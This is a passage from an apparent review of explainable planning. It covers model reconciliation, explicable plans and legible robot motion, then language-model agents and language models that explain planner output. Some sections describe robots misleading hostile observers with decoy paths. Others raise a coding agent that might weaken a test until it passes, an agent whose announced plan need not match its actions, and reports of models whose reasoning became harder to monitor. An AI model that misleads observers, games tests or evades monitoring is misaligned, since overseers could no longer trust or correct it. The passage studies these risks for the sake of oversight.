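A faster version replaces the test for optimality with three checks. First, the agent's plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either its cost must be lower there than before the corrections, or the plan the human expected must fail there. Third, each action must contribute something that a later action or the goal needs. An incomplete explanation can pass these checks. For two logistics problems, the faster version returned three corrections when the shortest complete explanation had five.

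Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans. Optimal planning is undecidable for systems with continuous change, so no program can always tell whether an explanation for such a system is complete. Many users probably don't need proof that a plan is the best possible, because they only want to know whether it works or whether it is better than the one they had in mind.

### Doing what people expect

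Explanations take the listener's time, and a robot in a collapsed building or on Mars may have very little bandwidth for them. The alternative is an explicable plan, which works in M^R and has about the same cost in M^H as the plan the human expects. The agent accepts a higher cost in its own model to do what the human expected.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) illustrates this with a Mars rover whose new software lets it carry all its samples at once. A Martian watching the rover knows only an older, very cautious version of it. To photograph a target, the rover only needs to drive to a suitable spot and take the picture, but the Martian expects it first to collect soil, transmit the data, empty its store, collect a rock and transmit that data too. The rover can perform these five unnecessary actions, or explain up to six differences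 between its model and the Martian's to the impatient Martian.

An explicable plan isn't always possible. The human expects Fetch to drive with its arm out, which it can't do, so it has to explain its plan instead. Even when an explicable plan is possible, it leaves the human's mistake uncorrected, so the agent may have to choose a worse plan again next time.

The agent can also combine the two approaches. Chakraborti and colleagues have the planner choose the plan π and explanation E that minimise

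|E| + α × (c(π, M^R) − c*(M^R)),

where |E| is the number of corrections and π has to be optimal in the human's corrected model. The constant α sets how many corrections one unit of extra plan cost is worth. If α is zero, the planner chooses whatever needs the least explaining. If α is large enough, it chooses a plan that is optimal in M^R, along with the shortest explanation for it.

In their rescue demonstration, a robot has to photograph a location in a damaged building, but rubble blocks the route its commander expects it to take. The robot can take a route that the collapse opened up, but explaining this plan requires three corrections to the commander's map. Or it can clear rubble from another corridor, which takes more work but needs only one correction. Even this more explicable plan needs some explanation, because the expected route is blocked.

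### The search-and-rescue studies

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues reported two studies of how people give and receive such explanations, both set in a damaged building. In the first, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with a planned route beside a teammate's outdated map, and marked the changes that would convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve participants received only these instructions, and most of their explanations gave every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

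Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that in many cases people naturally produce explanations of these types. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the participants had a map to correct and half the result came from asking them to be brief. The study shows that people can find a minimal set of corrections when they try. The first group may have preferred full explanations because there were few differences and no time limit.

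The participants' responses suggest that corrections aren't always enough. More of them agreed that map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in plain text. Some compared the route with particular alternatives or added up the costs. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer from watching, such as that a corridor is clear when the robot has just driven through it.

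In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether plans on 12 maps were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They were also told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But everyone could ask for explanations, so the study had no comparison group to show how well people would have judged the plans without them.

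The study also measured what each approach costs the robot:

| Type of plan | Average plan cost | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | 0 |

Switching from the optimal plan to the balanced plan removes 1.5 corrections on average and adds 3 units of plan cost. Removing the last correction adds another 7.5 units, which would rarely be worthwhile unless communication was very difficult. These averages come from different sets of maps, so they only roughly indicate the trade-off for any one task.

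People still asked for explanations of explicable plans about a third of the time, although these plans were already optimal on their own maps. This was much less often than for the other plans, but it shows that a plan can match someone's model without the person noticing. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of finding the best route on a map. The result is based on only 40 cases.

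Both samples were small. The first study recruited students by email, and the participants in the second were aged 19 to 31. The models also differed only in the map. The search treats a blocked corridor and a hidden effect of an action as the same kind of edit, but people may not see them that way. They can take in a correction to a map at a glance, whereas the Fetch example takes some thought even with only three differences.

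### When nobody has the human's model

The most common objection to model reconciliation is that the planner needs M^H, but nobody has a written copy of another person's beliefs. The 2017 paper assumes that M^H is available in PDDL. Sreedharan and colleagues note that watching people do a task themselves doesn't solve the problem, because it shows what they believe about their own actions, not what they believe about the robot's.

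One solution is to mark the uncertain parts of M^H and look for corrections that work however those parts turn out. In one rescue example, the robot's planner is unsure about four facts in the commander's model, which makes 16 possible models. Checking each one would be slow, so the search tests corrections against only the easiest and hardest models. In the easiest, every uncertain fact that would help a plan is true and every uncertain obstacle is absent. The hardest is the reverse. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all 16, and if it is also optimal in the easiest, it is optimal in all 16.

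The drawback is redundancy, since the commander in this example already knew one of the explanation's three corrections. The robot can avoid this by first asking what the commander knows. If the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed, for instance, the plan may be optimal in all the remaining possible models and need no explanation.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed human model with degrees of belief. An explanation then has to raise the probability that the human assigns to the conclusion. The paper illustrates this with abstract symbols, but the same numbers fit a robot that plans to leave by the east door, which is open. The human thinks that the alarm is probably on and that the door probably doesn't stay open when the alarm is on, and gives the robot a 50% chance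 of getting out.

Telling the human that the door is open, and that the robot can leave through an open door, would raise this probability to 100% if they believed both statements. But they initially give the two statements together a probability of just under 10%, because they conflict with the belief about the alarm. The explanation also has to reject that belief by saying that the door can be open while the alarm is on. If the human accepts this, the probability of the two statements rises to 50%. In the original version of model reconciliation, the human adopts every correction, but here the planner has to consider whether they will believe it.

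This doesn't remove the objection, because the planner needs the human's probabilities in advance. Other approaches need less information. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a program that learns from people's feedback whether a plan's steps make sense to them after given messages, so it never needs M^H. This works only if later users think like the people who gave the feedback. Another approach assumes that the human has a simplified or even empty version of the agent's model, and adds details until the human's alternative plan fails. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to guess the differences between the human's and agent's models from the user's question.

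A related objection is that the method treats M^R as the truth. Vasileiou and colleagues consider this reasonable because the explanation is from the agent's point of view. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that in real settings neither the robot nor the human is likely to start with a complete model, so corrections should go both ways. This seems right for robots that work alongside people. If the commander knows that a floor is unsafe and the robot's map doesn't show it, the plan really is wrong, and explaining it with the robot's model would make matters worse.

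### When people don't reason like planners

The method also assumes that people can find an optimal plan in their own model. If they can't, a plan may not make sense to them even after the explanation makes it optimal in that model. Someone can know all the rules of chess and still not see why a grandmaster's move is best, and some participants in the rescue study seem to have had similar trouble with a map. Simplified models can help because they give people less to think about. Another option is to explain the plan in stages.

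Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, imagine a voice assistant on a morning when its user has run out of coffee beans, has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime, and can't use the car. Instead of listing all this at once, the assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee, and the car when it's time to call a taxi. They developed three ways to divide up an explanation like this:

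- In the first, each stage makes the human's expected plan match the agent's plan up to that point, and later corrections must not make earlier actions look wrong.
- The second explains only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person doesn't look back.
- The third allows for several equally good plans in the human's model, and only one of them has to begin like the agent's.

An online study tested these methods with a simulated rover. The participants' introduction to the task left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera. Participants then judged which of 30 actions were questionable while solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random insertions.

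| Explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete, all at once | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Minimally complete, split up at random | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Staged, matching the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Staged, next action only | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Staged, matching any optimal plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

Participants also reported a lower workload with the staged explanations. Splitting up the explanation at random made the results worse, so the benefit came from giving each correction when it was needed, not from giving smaller portions. One weakness is that Zakershahrak and colleagues used only 94 of 150 responses because they excluded people who missed the two random actions, which removed some of the worst performers at the task they were measuring. But each of the five groups kept 18 to 20 of its 30 members, so the exclusions probably don't explain the differences between groups.

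The order of the corrections also matters. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Amy suggests a trip to an outlet. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. All three statements are true, but Amy keeps planning the trip until she hears the last one. The same problem arises with Fetch if the human hears that moving requires crouching before hearing that tucking crouches the robot.

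To learn which order people prefer, this team had participants explain hazards to someone trapped in a building. In both settings tested, the learned preferences depended strongly on how much each new fact changed the listener's plan, which suggests that people replan as they listen. In the second setting, an escape from a damaged nuclear plant, new participants received the warnings in one of three orders. With the learned order, 26 of 27 found the correct plan, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when the warnings were sorted by distance from the start. The difference between the learned and random orders could easily be chance. The evidence that the learned order reduces effort is stronger. Participants who received it reported a significantly lower workload than either of the other groups.

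## Can an agent act so that its goal is clear without an explanation?

An explicable plan needs no explanation because it matches the plan the human expects. But people can only expect a particular plan if they know the agent's goal, and they often don't know it. Someone clearing a table with a robot may see its arm move towards two bottles that stand close together, and need to know which one it is about to take. The robot can make this clear by how it moves its arm.

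*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal from the action quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares legible motion to the careful handwriting we use for other people, and predictable motion to the everyday handwriting that a friend would expect to find in our diary.

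### Inferring a goal from a path

To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so a goal becomes less probable the more the path so far wastes on the way to it. Suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. For each possible goal G, the waste is

extra(G) = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from Q to G − lowest cost from S to G.

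The probability of G is then proportional to exp(−extra(G)) times how probable G seemed before the robot moved. The legibility score is a weighted average of the true goal's probability over the whole path. The weights can favour the early part of the path, because an observer gains little from recognising the goal just as the robot arrives.

For example, a robot starts at (0,0) on a small grid where each step costs 1. Its possible goals are A at (−2,4) and B at (2,4), which are both six steps away and seem equally likely at first. Its true goal is A.

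| Step | Probability of A, going up first | Probability of A, going left first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.644 | 0.965 |

If the agent goes up first, the observer learns nothing for four steps, because those steps are on a shortest path to both goals. If it goes left first, the shortest way to B after one step takes seven more steps, for a total of eight. That is two more than necessary, so the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88. After a second step left, there are four extra steps and the probability is 0.98. The averages in the table give every step equal weight. Dragan and Srinivasa give the example of weights that fall steadily to zero at the last step. With those weights, the scores are 0.53 for going up first and 0.95 for going left first.

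### When clarity costs extra steps

Both paths in the grid take six steps, so the robot can be legible without taking a longer path. If a shelf fills the six squares with corners at (−2,1) and (−1,3), the only six-step path to A goes up the middle and turns left at the top, and the average probability of A is still 0.64. The robot could instead go round the far side of the shelf, with three steps left, four up and one right. The probability of A is then 0.50 after one step, 0.88 after two and 0.98 from the third step on, which averages 0.91. But this path takes eight steps, and someone who knew that the goal was A would not expect it.

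For a robot arm, the two properties conflict more often, because the most efficient path is usually a single direct line. To show that it is reaching for the bottle on the right, the arm has to swing further right than necessary. Dragan and Srinivasa got this exaggeration, which is also a standard principle of animation, by maximising the legibility score rather than programming it in. With three goals in a row, exaggeration doesn't help the middle one, since any bend would point to one of its neighbours.

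The shelf example also shows a flaw in the model. The cost of the path so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels out when the model scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The modelled observer therefore favours a goal however inefficient the path to it is, as long as the path is even less efficient for the other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in some cases maximising legibility can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable. Real people would start to think that the robot was broken or heading somewhere else, so the planner needs a limit on the cost of the path.

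They tested this limit with 297 people, who watched a video of a moving dot and stopped it when they knew the dot's goal. Loosening the limit improved the legibility scores, but only up to a point. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. They were less confident about the most exaggerated path than about the best one, and more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

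An earlier experiment with 432 people compared predictable and legible motion by a dot, a human and HERB, a two-armed robot. People recognised the goal better from the legible motion, but the effect was small: the average score for speed and accuracy was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion. The motion designed to be predictable matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. The method depends on knowing what people consider efficient, and people may not agree on that for an unfamiliar robot.

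Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, found much larger effects when a person and a robot share control of the robot's movement. The robot infers which object the person wants and helps them reach it, and legible motion shows the person which object the robot has inferred. In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is about chance, and 96% or 99% of the time with legible motion, depending on its strength. On a real arm with 15 participants, legible motion reduced steering effort by 27%, but the task took 12% longer.

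These tasks suited legible motion unusually well, because the two objects were so close together that a direct path hardly distinguished them. Some participants also found the strongest setting too assertive. Liu and colleagues didn't test cases where the robot was confident and wrong, and they warn that its motion could then make the mistake harder for the user to override.

### From arm movements to task plans

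A plan to load and deliver pallets has no line to bend, but the choice and order of its actions can also point to one goal rather than another. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, a paper that dates from a 2021 workshop, show how to get legible plans from ordinary PDDL planners:

1. A planner finds up to 200 different plans for the true goal.
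2. At each point in each plan, the program takes the actions so far and finds the cheapest plan for every candidate goal that includes them. To force these actions into the plan, it adds markers to the model, much as Krarup and colleagues do with a user's foil.
3. For each goal, it divides the cost of an optimal plan by the cost of this restricted plan. The result is 1 if the actions waste nothing, and lower if they do. Goals with higher ratios get higher probabilities.
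4. It averages the legibility over all steps of each plan, subtracts a penalty for length, and selects the plan with the best result.

They tested the method on ten problems from each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows the results for seven of these domains when the observer sees every action. Each figure compares the selected plan with an optimal one, so 1.43 means 43% more than the optimal plan.

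| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

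Persiani and Hellström write that lengthening a plan could always make it more legible, but legibility did not improve in the intrusion problems and barely improved in the grid problems. In the campus problems, plans that were 10% longer were about 30% more legible. The extreme lengths in block stacking come from loops of actions that keep raising the score. Equal weights may be part of the cause, since every extra step after the goal has become clear raises the average. A small penalty removes most of these extra steps, but also much of the gain in legibility.

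Observers often miss part of what happens, so the program randomly dropped some actions and their details before the modelled observer drew conclusions. With 80% missing and no penalty for length, the gain in logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.15, while in intrusion detection it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. Persiani and Hellström suspect missing information does less harm where each goal has actions of its own, but they conclude that the effect is hard to predict for a new domain.

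The observer's model of the task may also differ from the agent's. In one rescue example, a scout robot moves through a building while a commander follows its position on a map without obstacles. The robot has to judge legibility by the commander's map, which is part of the human's model, M^H, but the path's actual cost depends on the robot's own model, M^R. Its legible path crosses rough ground to stay away from rooms it isn't heading for. To the commander, who doesn't know about the obstacles, this looks like an easy route.

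*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) treats such problems in a more general framework, where actions can have uncertain outcomes. The planner keeps track of what the observer has seen and what they probably believe as a result. It can then choose a path partly because the observer will see the robot there. Legibility here means keeping the observer's belief close to certainty about the true goal, and that goal may change along the way. Predictability means that the observer can usually guess the next action or state.

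There is less evidence that people benefit from legible task plans than from legible arm movements. Persiani and Hellström tested only modelled observers and left human judgements to future work. For settings with uncertain outcomes, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) reports initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better.

### Hiding a goal from some observers

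A planner that can estimate what an observer will infer can also mislead them. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the mental models used to produce explanations can equally be used to deceive. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that puts the two uses at opposite ends of one scale. The user sets a number between −1, for the most ambiguous motion, and 1, for the most legible.

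Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, plan a robot's path for several observers at once. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a "motive" between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly), which sets how much weight the planner gives to that observer's inference about the robot's goal. The robot tries to be legible to friendly observers where they can see it. With hostile observers, it either heads for a decoy goal and turns toward its real one as late as possible, or stays out of their sight. The table gives the legibility score for each observer.

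| Setting | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views overlap in part | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of hostile view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view (motive 1) inside hostile view (−0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view (motive −1) inside friendly view (0.25) | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
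| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The robot can inform one observer and mislead the other only where they see different parts of its path. When one observer's view lies entirely inside the other's, the decoy lowers both scores by similar amounts. The zero for staying out of sight makes the method look better than it is, because Yammanuru and colleagues define the probability of the true goal as zero when the observer sees nothing, even though that observer could still guess.

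All these observers are formulas, with fixed positions and motives that the robot knows. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that a person who saw the same trick several times might learn to expect it.

### What a language-model agent would need

To apply these methods to a language-model agent, someone has to supply the same three things: a list of candidate goals, a cost for each path, and a model of the observer. For example, a coding agent that is supposed to repair a failing test might list the files, open the test and run it. These steps are consistent with both fixing the bug and weakening the test until it passes.

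Those two goals are easy to list, but the agent could have a goal that nobody thought of. The listed goals would then still share all the probability, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Lepers and colleagues' treatment of explicable behaviour partly remedies this by adding random behaviour to the list of possibilities. An observer model that includes it could at least indicate that the actions fit none of the known goals.

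The cost function is harder to define. We could count tool calls, but reading ten files before changing one may be wasteful or careful, depending on the code. People disagreed about how HERB would reach for a bottle, and they probably agree even less about how an efficient coding agent behaves. The observer model also depends on whether the user reads the whole execution trace, a summary or only the final message.

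In a narrow task, such as using a booking site with a fixed list of jobs, a developer could write all this down. The scoring would then work regardless of how the agent chose its actions. The language model could even generate alternative plans and a program could pick the most legible one, although the program couldn't check whether these text plans were valid.

More simply, the agent can announce its goal in a text plan. This is quicker than waiting for its actions to reveal the goal, and the text can name goals that no one listed in advance. The scout robot in the rescue example does both, announcing its goal at the start and then moving legibly. The two methods provide different kinds of evidence, because a robot must travel farther to mislead an observer with a decoy path, but an agent can write a misleading sentence as easily as an accurate one. Nothing in the agent's loop forces the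 next tool call to match the text, so experiments have to test whether agents follow their announced plans.

An observer with a model of costs can check the announcement against the robot's actions. Suppose the robot in the open grid announces that it is going to A, and the observer gives this a probability of 0.90. If the robot goes up, the probability stays at 0.90 for four steps, because the movement fits both goals. If it goes right, the probability falls to 0.55 after one step and 0.14 after two. If it goes left, the probability rises to 0.99 after one step. Legible behaviour is therefore still useful after an announcement, because it lets the observer test the announcement early. Someone reading an agent's text plan can only use judgement to compare the plan with the agent's actions.

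### Two meanings of "legible"

Researchers also describe reasoning text as legible, but they usually mean that a person can read and follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade the text for this from 0 to 4. Gibberish scores 0, as does text in a different language from the user's. Text can get a 4 even if it is confused or "uninformative of the model's final output". A separate score, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Emmons and colleagues distinguish both scores from faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer.

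On hard questions that the models had answered correctly, four of the five models tested scored above 99% for legibility, and the fifth scored 97%. An observer might still be unable to tell early on what an agent using one of these models was trying to achieve. The coding agent, for example, could write a perfectly readable paragraph about the test file that fits both of its possible goals. An arm that bends away from the wrong bottle is legible in Dragan and colleagues' sense, even though it produces no text.

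Readable text can also become less useful for oversight. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning text was still "legible". OpenAI reported that monitorability decreased substantially for GPT-6 Astra, which can complete many more tasks without generating reasoning text.

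## Can a language model explain a plan that a planner made?

Language models are good at turning questions in ordinary language into fixed forms like those that Krarup and colleagues' users had to fill in. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models handle the conversation, a conventional planner makes the plans, and another program computes the explanations from the planning model. The explanations show which goals fit together, so if the plan leaves out something the user wanted, they can see what to give up to get it.

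### Goals that cannot all be met

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the kids to a sports match (M). The match and the cooking happen in the evening, so no plan includes both.

A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but that becomes achievable if the parent drops any one of them. The only conflict here is {C, M}. All three goals together are also impossible, but they don't count as a conflict because dropping the shopping still leaves C and M, which no plan can achieve together. A correction is a smallest set of goals to drop so that a plan can achieve all the others. The corrections here are {C} and {M}.

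A correction has to contain at least one goal from every conflict, since any conflict it missed would still block the plan. The corrections are exactly the sets that do this with no goal to spare, which mathematicians call minimal hitting sets. A larger example, from the instructions that Fouilhé and colleagues wrote for their language model, has seven goals and five conflicts:

1. Alice's basketball, Alice hanging out, laundry
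2. Alice hanging out, cooking lunch
3. Laundry, cooking lunch
4. Alice's basketball, cooking lunch
5. Alice's homework, Alice hanging out

No goal appears in all five conflicts, so the family has to give up at least two goals. The smallest correction is to drop lunch and hanging out. The three other corrections each drop three goals. The numbers of conflicts and corrections can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

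### One question from start to finish

Suppose the current plan includes the match but not dinner, and the parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

1. A language model classifies this as a "how" question and matches "cook dinner" to the goal C.
2. The chat window shows the parent how the system has interpreted the question.
3. The explanation program looks for corrections that keep C. Only {M} does. The program would also remove from it any goals that the current plan already misses, but there are none.
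4. A second language model receives {M} and writes: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

To answer "Why can't I cook dinner?", the program uses conflicts instead. It takes every conflict made up of C and goals that the plan already achieves, removes C from each, and returns what is left, which is again {M}. The system handles six types of question, which the researchers collected from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Unlike the method with compiled foils, it doesn't produce a hypothetical plan.

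The language models do some of the reasoning as well as translating. If the user asks a follow-up question, the model that writes the answers uses the conflicts and corrections it already has, without calling the program again. In the larger example, a user asks which conflicts would remain after dropping lunch, and the language model has to work out itself that the first and the fifth would.

### A chat window against fixed templates

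Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system with 131 people recruited online. Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 possible goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Each goal was worth one to three points, and participants received a bonus for a high total. The planner and the language models had no access to the points. The best solution, worth 27 points, gave up six goals, including the parent's drink with friends, even though no goal was worth more than the drink. One group asked questions in a chat window, where they could also click on suggested questions. The other group chose from a menu of the same six types of question and received answers built from templates.

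| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores is not statistically significant. Chat users asked half as many questions, but their 11.4 questions triggered 41.7 queries to the explanation program. One popular suggested question, whether any other goals could be added, checks every remaining goal at once. A template menu with a button for that question might have saved much of the same effort. Chat users clicked a suggestion for about 62% of their questions, so free typing was probably not chat's main advantage.

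They did rate the explanations as significantly more helpful than template users did. Those who asked more questions also tended to score higher (r = 0.33), which wasn't true of the template group. This doesn't show that asking questions raised the scores, because keen participants may both ask more and score higher, but we would then expect the same pattern in both groups.

The study had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that goal-conflict explanations were better than none. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved, but never the plans themselves. The results are therefore about choosing compatible goals, and they don't show whether a chat helps people understand a sequence of actions.

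The researchers reviewed 100 questions to check the first translation step. The language model correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91 of them. In most of the errors, it either asked for clarification unnecessarily or treated a new question as a follow-up and so answered without the explanation program.

They switched off another component, which turns new wishes into formal goals, so that everyone solved the same task. For example, it would translate "never bring kids shopping" into a formula stating that no kid is ever at the store. There is some evidence that such translation is feasible. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models goals written by video game testers, and each translated more than 92% of them correctly. The remaining errors could be harder to notice than a misrouted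 question, because the planner would give a correct answer about the wrong goal.

### What the answer leaves out

Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the final answers were correct. This is the study's most important gap, because users see only the answers, not the conflicts or corrections behind them. Even an exact computation doesn't help users if the answer misreports it or leaves part of it out.

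Suppose the answer about the five conflicts mentions only that basketball clashes with cooking lunch. This is true, but if the parent drops basketball, three other conflicts still block the plan. Omissions matter less when the answer gives a correction. The user needs only one of the four corrections, so the answer can omit the other three, but it must state that one in full.

In *Why Not?*, a paper on scheduling satellite images, Khan (2026) proposes a rule for the layer that puts an explanation into words. It may rephrase or reorder the solver's result but must not add claims. This rule prevents invented reasons, but it would still allow the half-true answer about basketball.

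In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model leaves out. Their system explains schedules, such as a student's plan of courses. If the student asks why a course isn't in a certain semester, the system adds a constraint that puts it there and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original. If no plan meets these requirements, a solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and OpenAI's GPT-4o explains them in words.

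When GPT-4o received the constraints as a plain list, its explanations included 64% of the reasons on average for course plans and 69% for project schedules. When it also received a graph of which constraints affected each other, the figures rose to 84% and 85%. The list alone was enough when there were fewer than five reasons.

In one example, eight reasons together prevent a student from taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The explanation from the list gave three: the student can take the course only once, and it has to come before each of two others. It didn't mention that a compulsory course depends on those two, or that the university offers each of the three only at certain times of year. Without these facts, the student could reasonably ask why the later courses can't move too.

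Models newer than GPT-4o still make this kind of mistake. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 models to explain why a set of rules had denied a request, such as one for public housing. These are not planning problems, but the logic is the same, because if several rules each block a request, the applicant has to deal with all of them. In one case, Google's small Gemma-4-12B told a family that their assets exceeded the limit. This was true, but the family also owned a suitable home, so they would have been turned down again after reducing their assets.

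The five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, had to work out the reasons for each denial from the rules. They cited enough facts for the applicant to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of denials with multiple reasons, but averaged 84% when there were four or more. Three small open models that received a complete list of reasons succeeded in 95% of cases on average. This supports computing the conflicts first and leaving only the wording to the language model, but it doesn't show that a model can reliably summarise dozens of conflicts.

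Arunkumar V also found that checking whether the stated reasons are true hardly helps detect the failures. Asking whether the applicant would succeed by acting on the explanation works much better. For plans, a program could test this exactly by removing the goals that the answer tells the user to give up and solving the task again.

In the family study, participants could do much the same by trying a new selection of goals, so bad advice about which goals to drop wasted only one attempt. A false statement that a goal was impossible could do more harm, because someone who believed it would have no reason to try for it.

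### A rover with uncertain travel times

*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar arrangement to a simulated rover based on NASA's VIPER mission. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites and survey the ground between them. Its speed depends on its direction, because the low sun interferes with the cameras, and on chance events such as wheel slip. The planner simulates many journeys with randomly sampled travel times and uses the results to choose the order of the sites.

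According to Ho and colleagues, contrastive explanations and model reconciliation don't transfer to a planner that produces continuous paths, because both methods depend on discrete, labelled actions. A continuous path has no obvious list of actions to force or forbid. The same route also takes a different time on each run, so there is no single cost to compare.

This overstates the difference. The planner does choose between named sites, and a standard algorithm finds the path from one to the next. Sarwar's version of contrastive explanation also handles continuous change. The rover assistant has a tool that forces a different order of sites and reruns the planner, which is the same idea as building a foil into the model. In one test, the forced order took 24.45 hours instead of 20.15, which exceeded the limit.

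Because of the uncertainty, a fair comparison of the two orders should look at how often each finishes within 24 hours. The original route did so in 99.5% of 200 simulated runs. A scientist would still need the same figure for the forced order.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 115 questions with increasing amounts of support:

| What the language model received | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
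| The question only | 26.7% |
| The question and instructions | 56.1% |
| Instructions and tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
| Instructions, tools, mission documents, planner code and results | 90.9% |

An answer is "faithful" here if the planner's results or the documents support its claims, even if it doesn't identify what caused the planner's choice. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers and agreed with human judgements 87.8% of the time on a sample of 50 answers.

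Even with full support, GPT-5.4 called all the expected tools with the expected settings only 46.8% of the time. Other calls can also lead to a correct answer, but a model can run the wrong simulation and accurately report its result.

The assistant was consistent when it looked up a fact or ran the planner under new conditions, but not when users asked why the path went a certain way or how the planner worked. The planner scores possible drill sites by a weighted sum of their scientific value and uncertainty. When users asked about this scoring in different words, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. It could answer some "why" questions more reliably by rerunning the planner and forcing it to choose the alternative, but a language model still has to recognise when to use such a tool.

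### Planning well and accounting for a plan

Fouilhé and colleagues leave planning to a conventional planner because, they argue, language models can't reliably solve complex planning tasks. They cite a paper by Corrêa and colleagues for this, among others, but its revised version argues that the latest models have overturned that conclusion. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, narrowly beating the best planner. It still solved 231, just behind the planner, when the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, so it doesn't depend much on familiar words. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the tasks even with the normal names.

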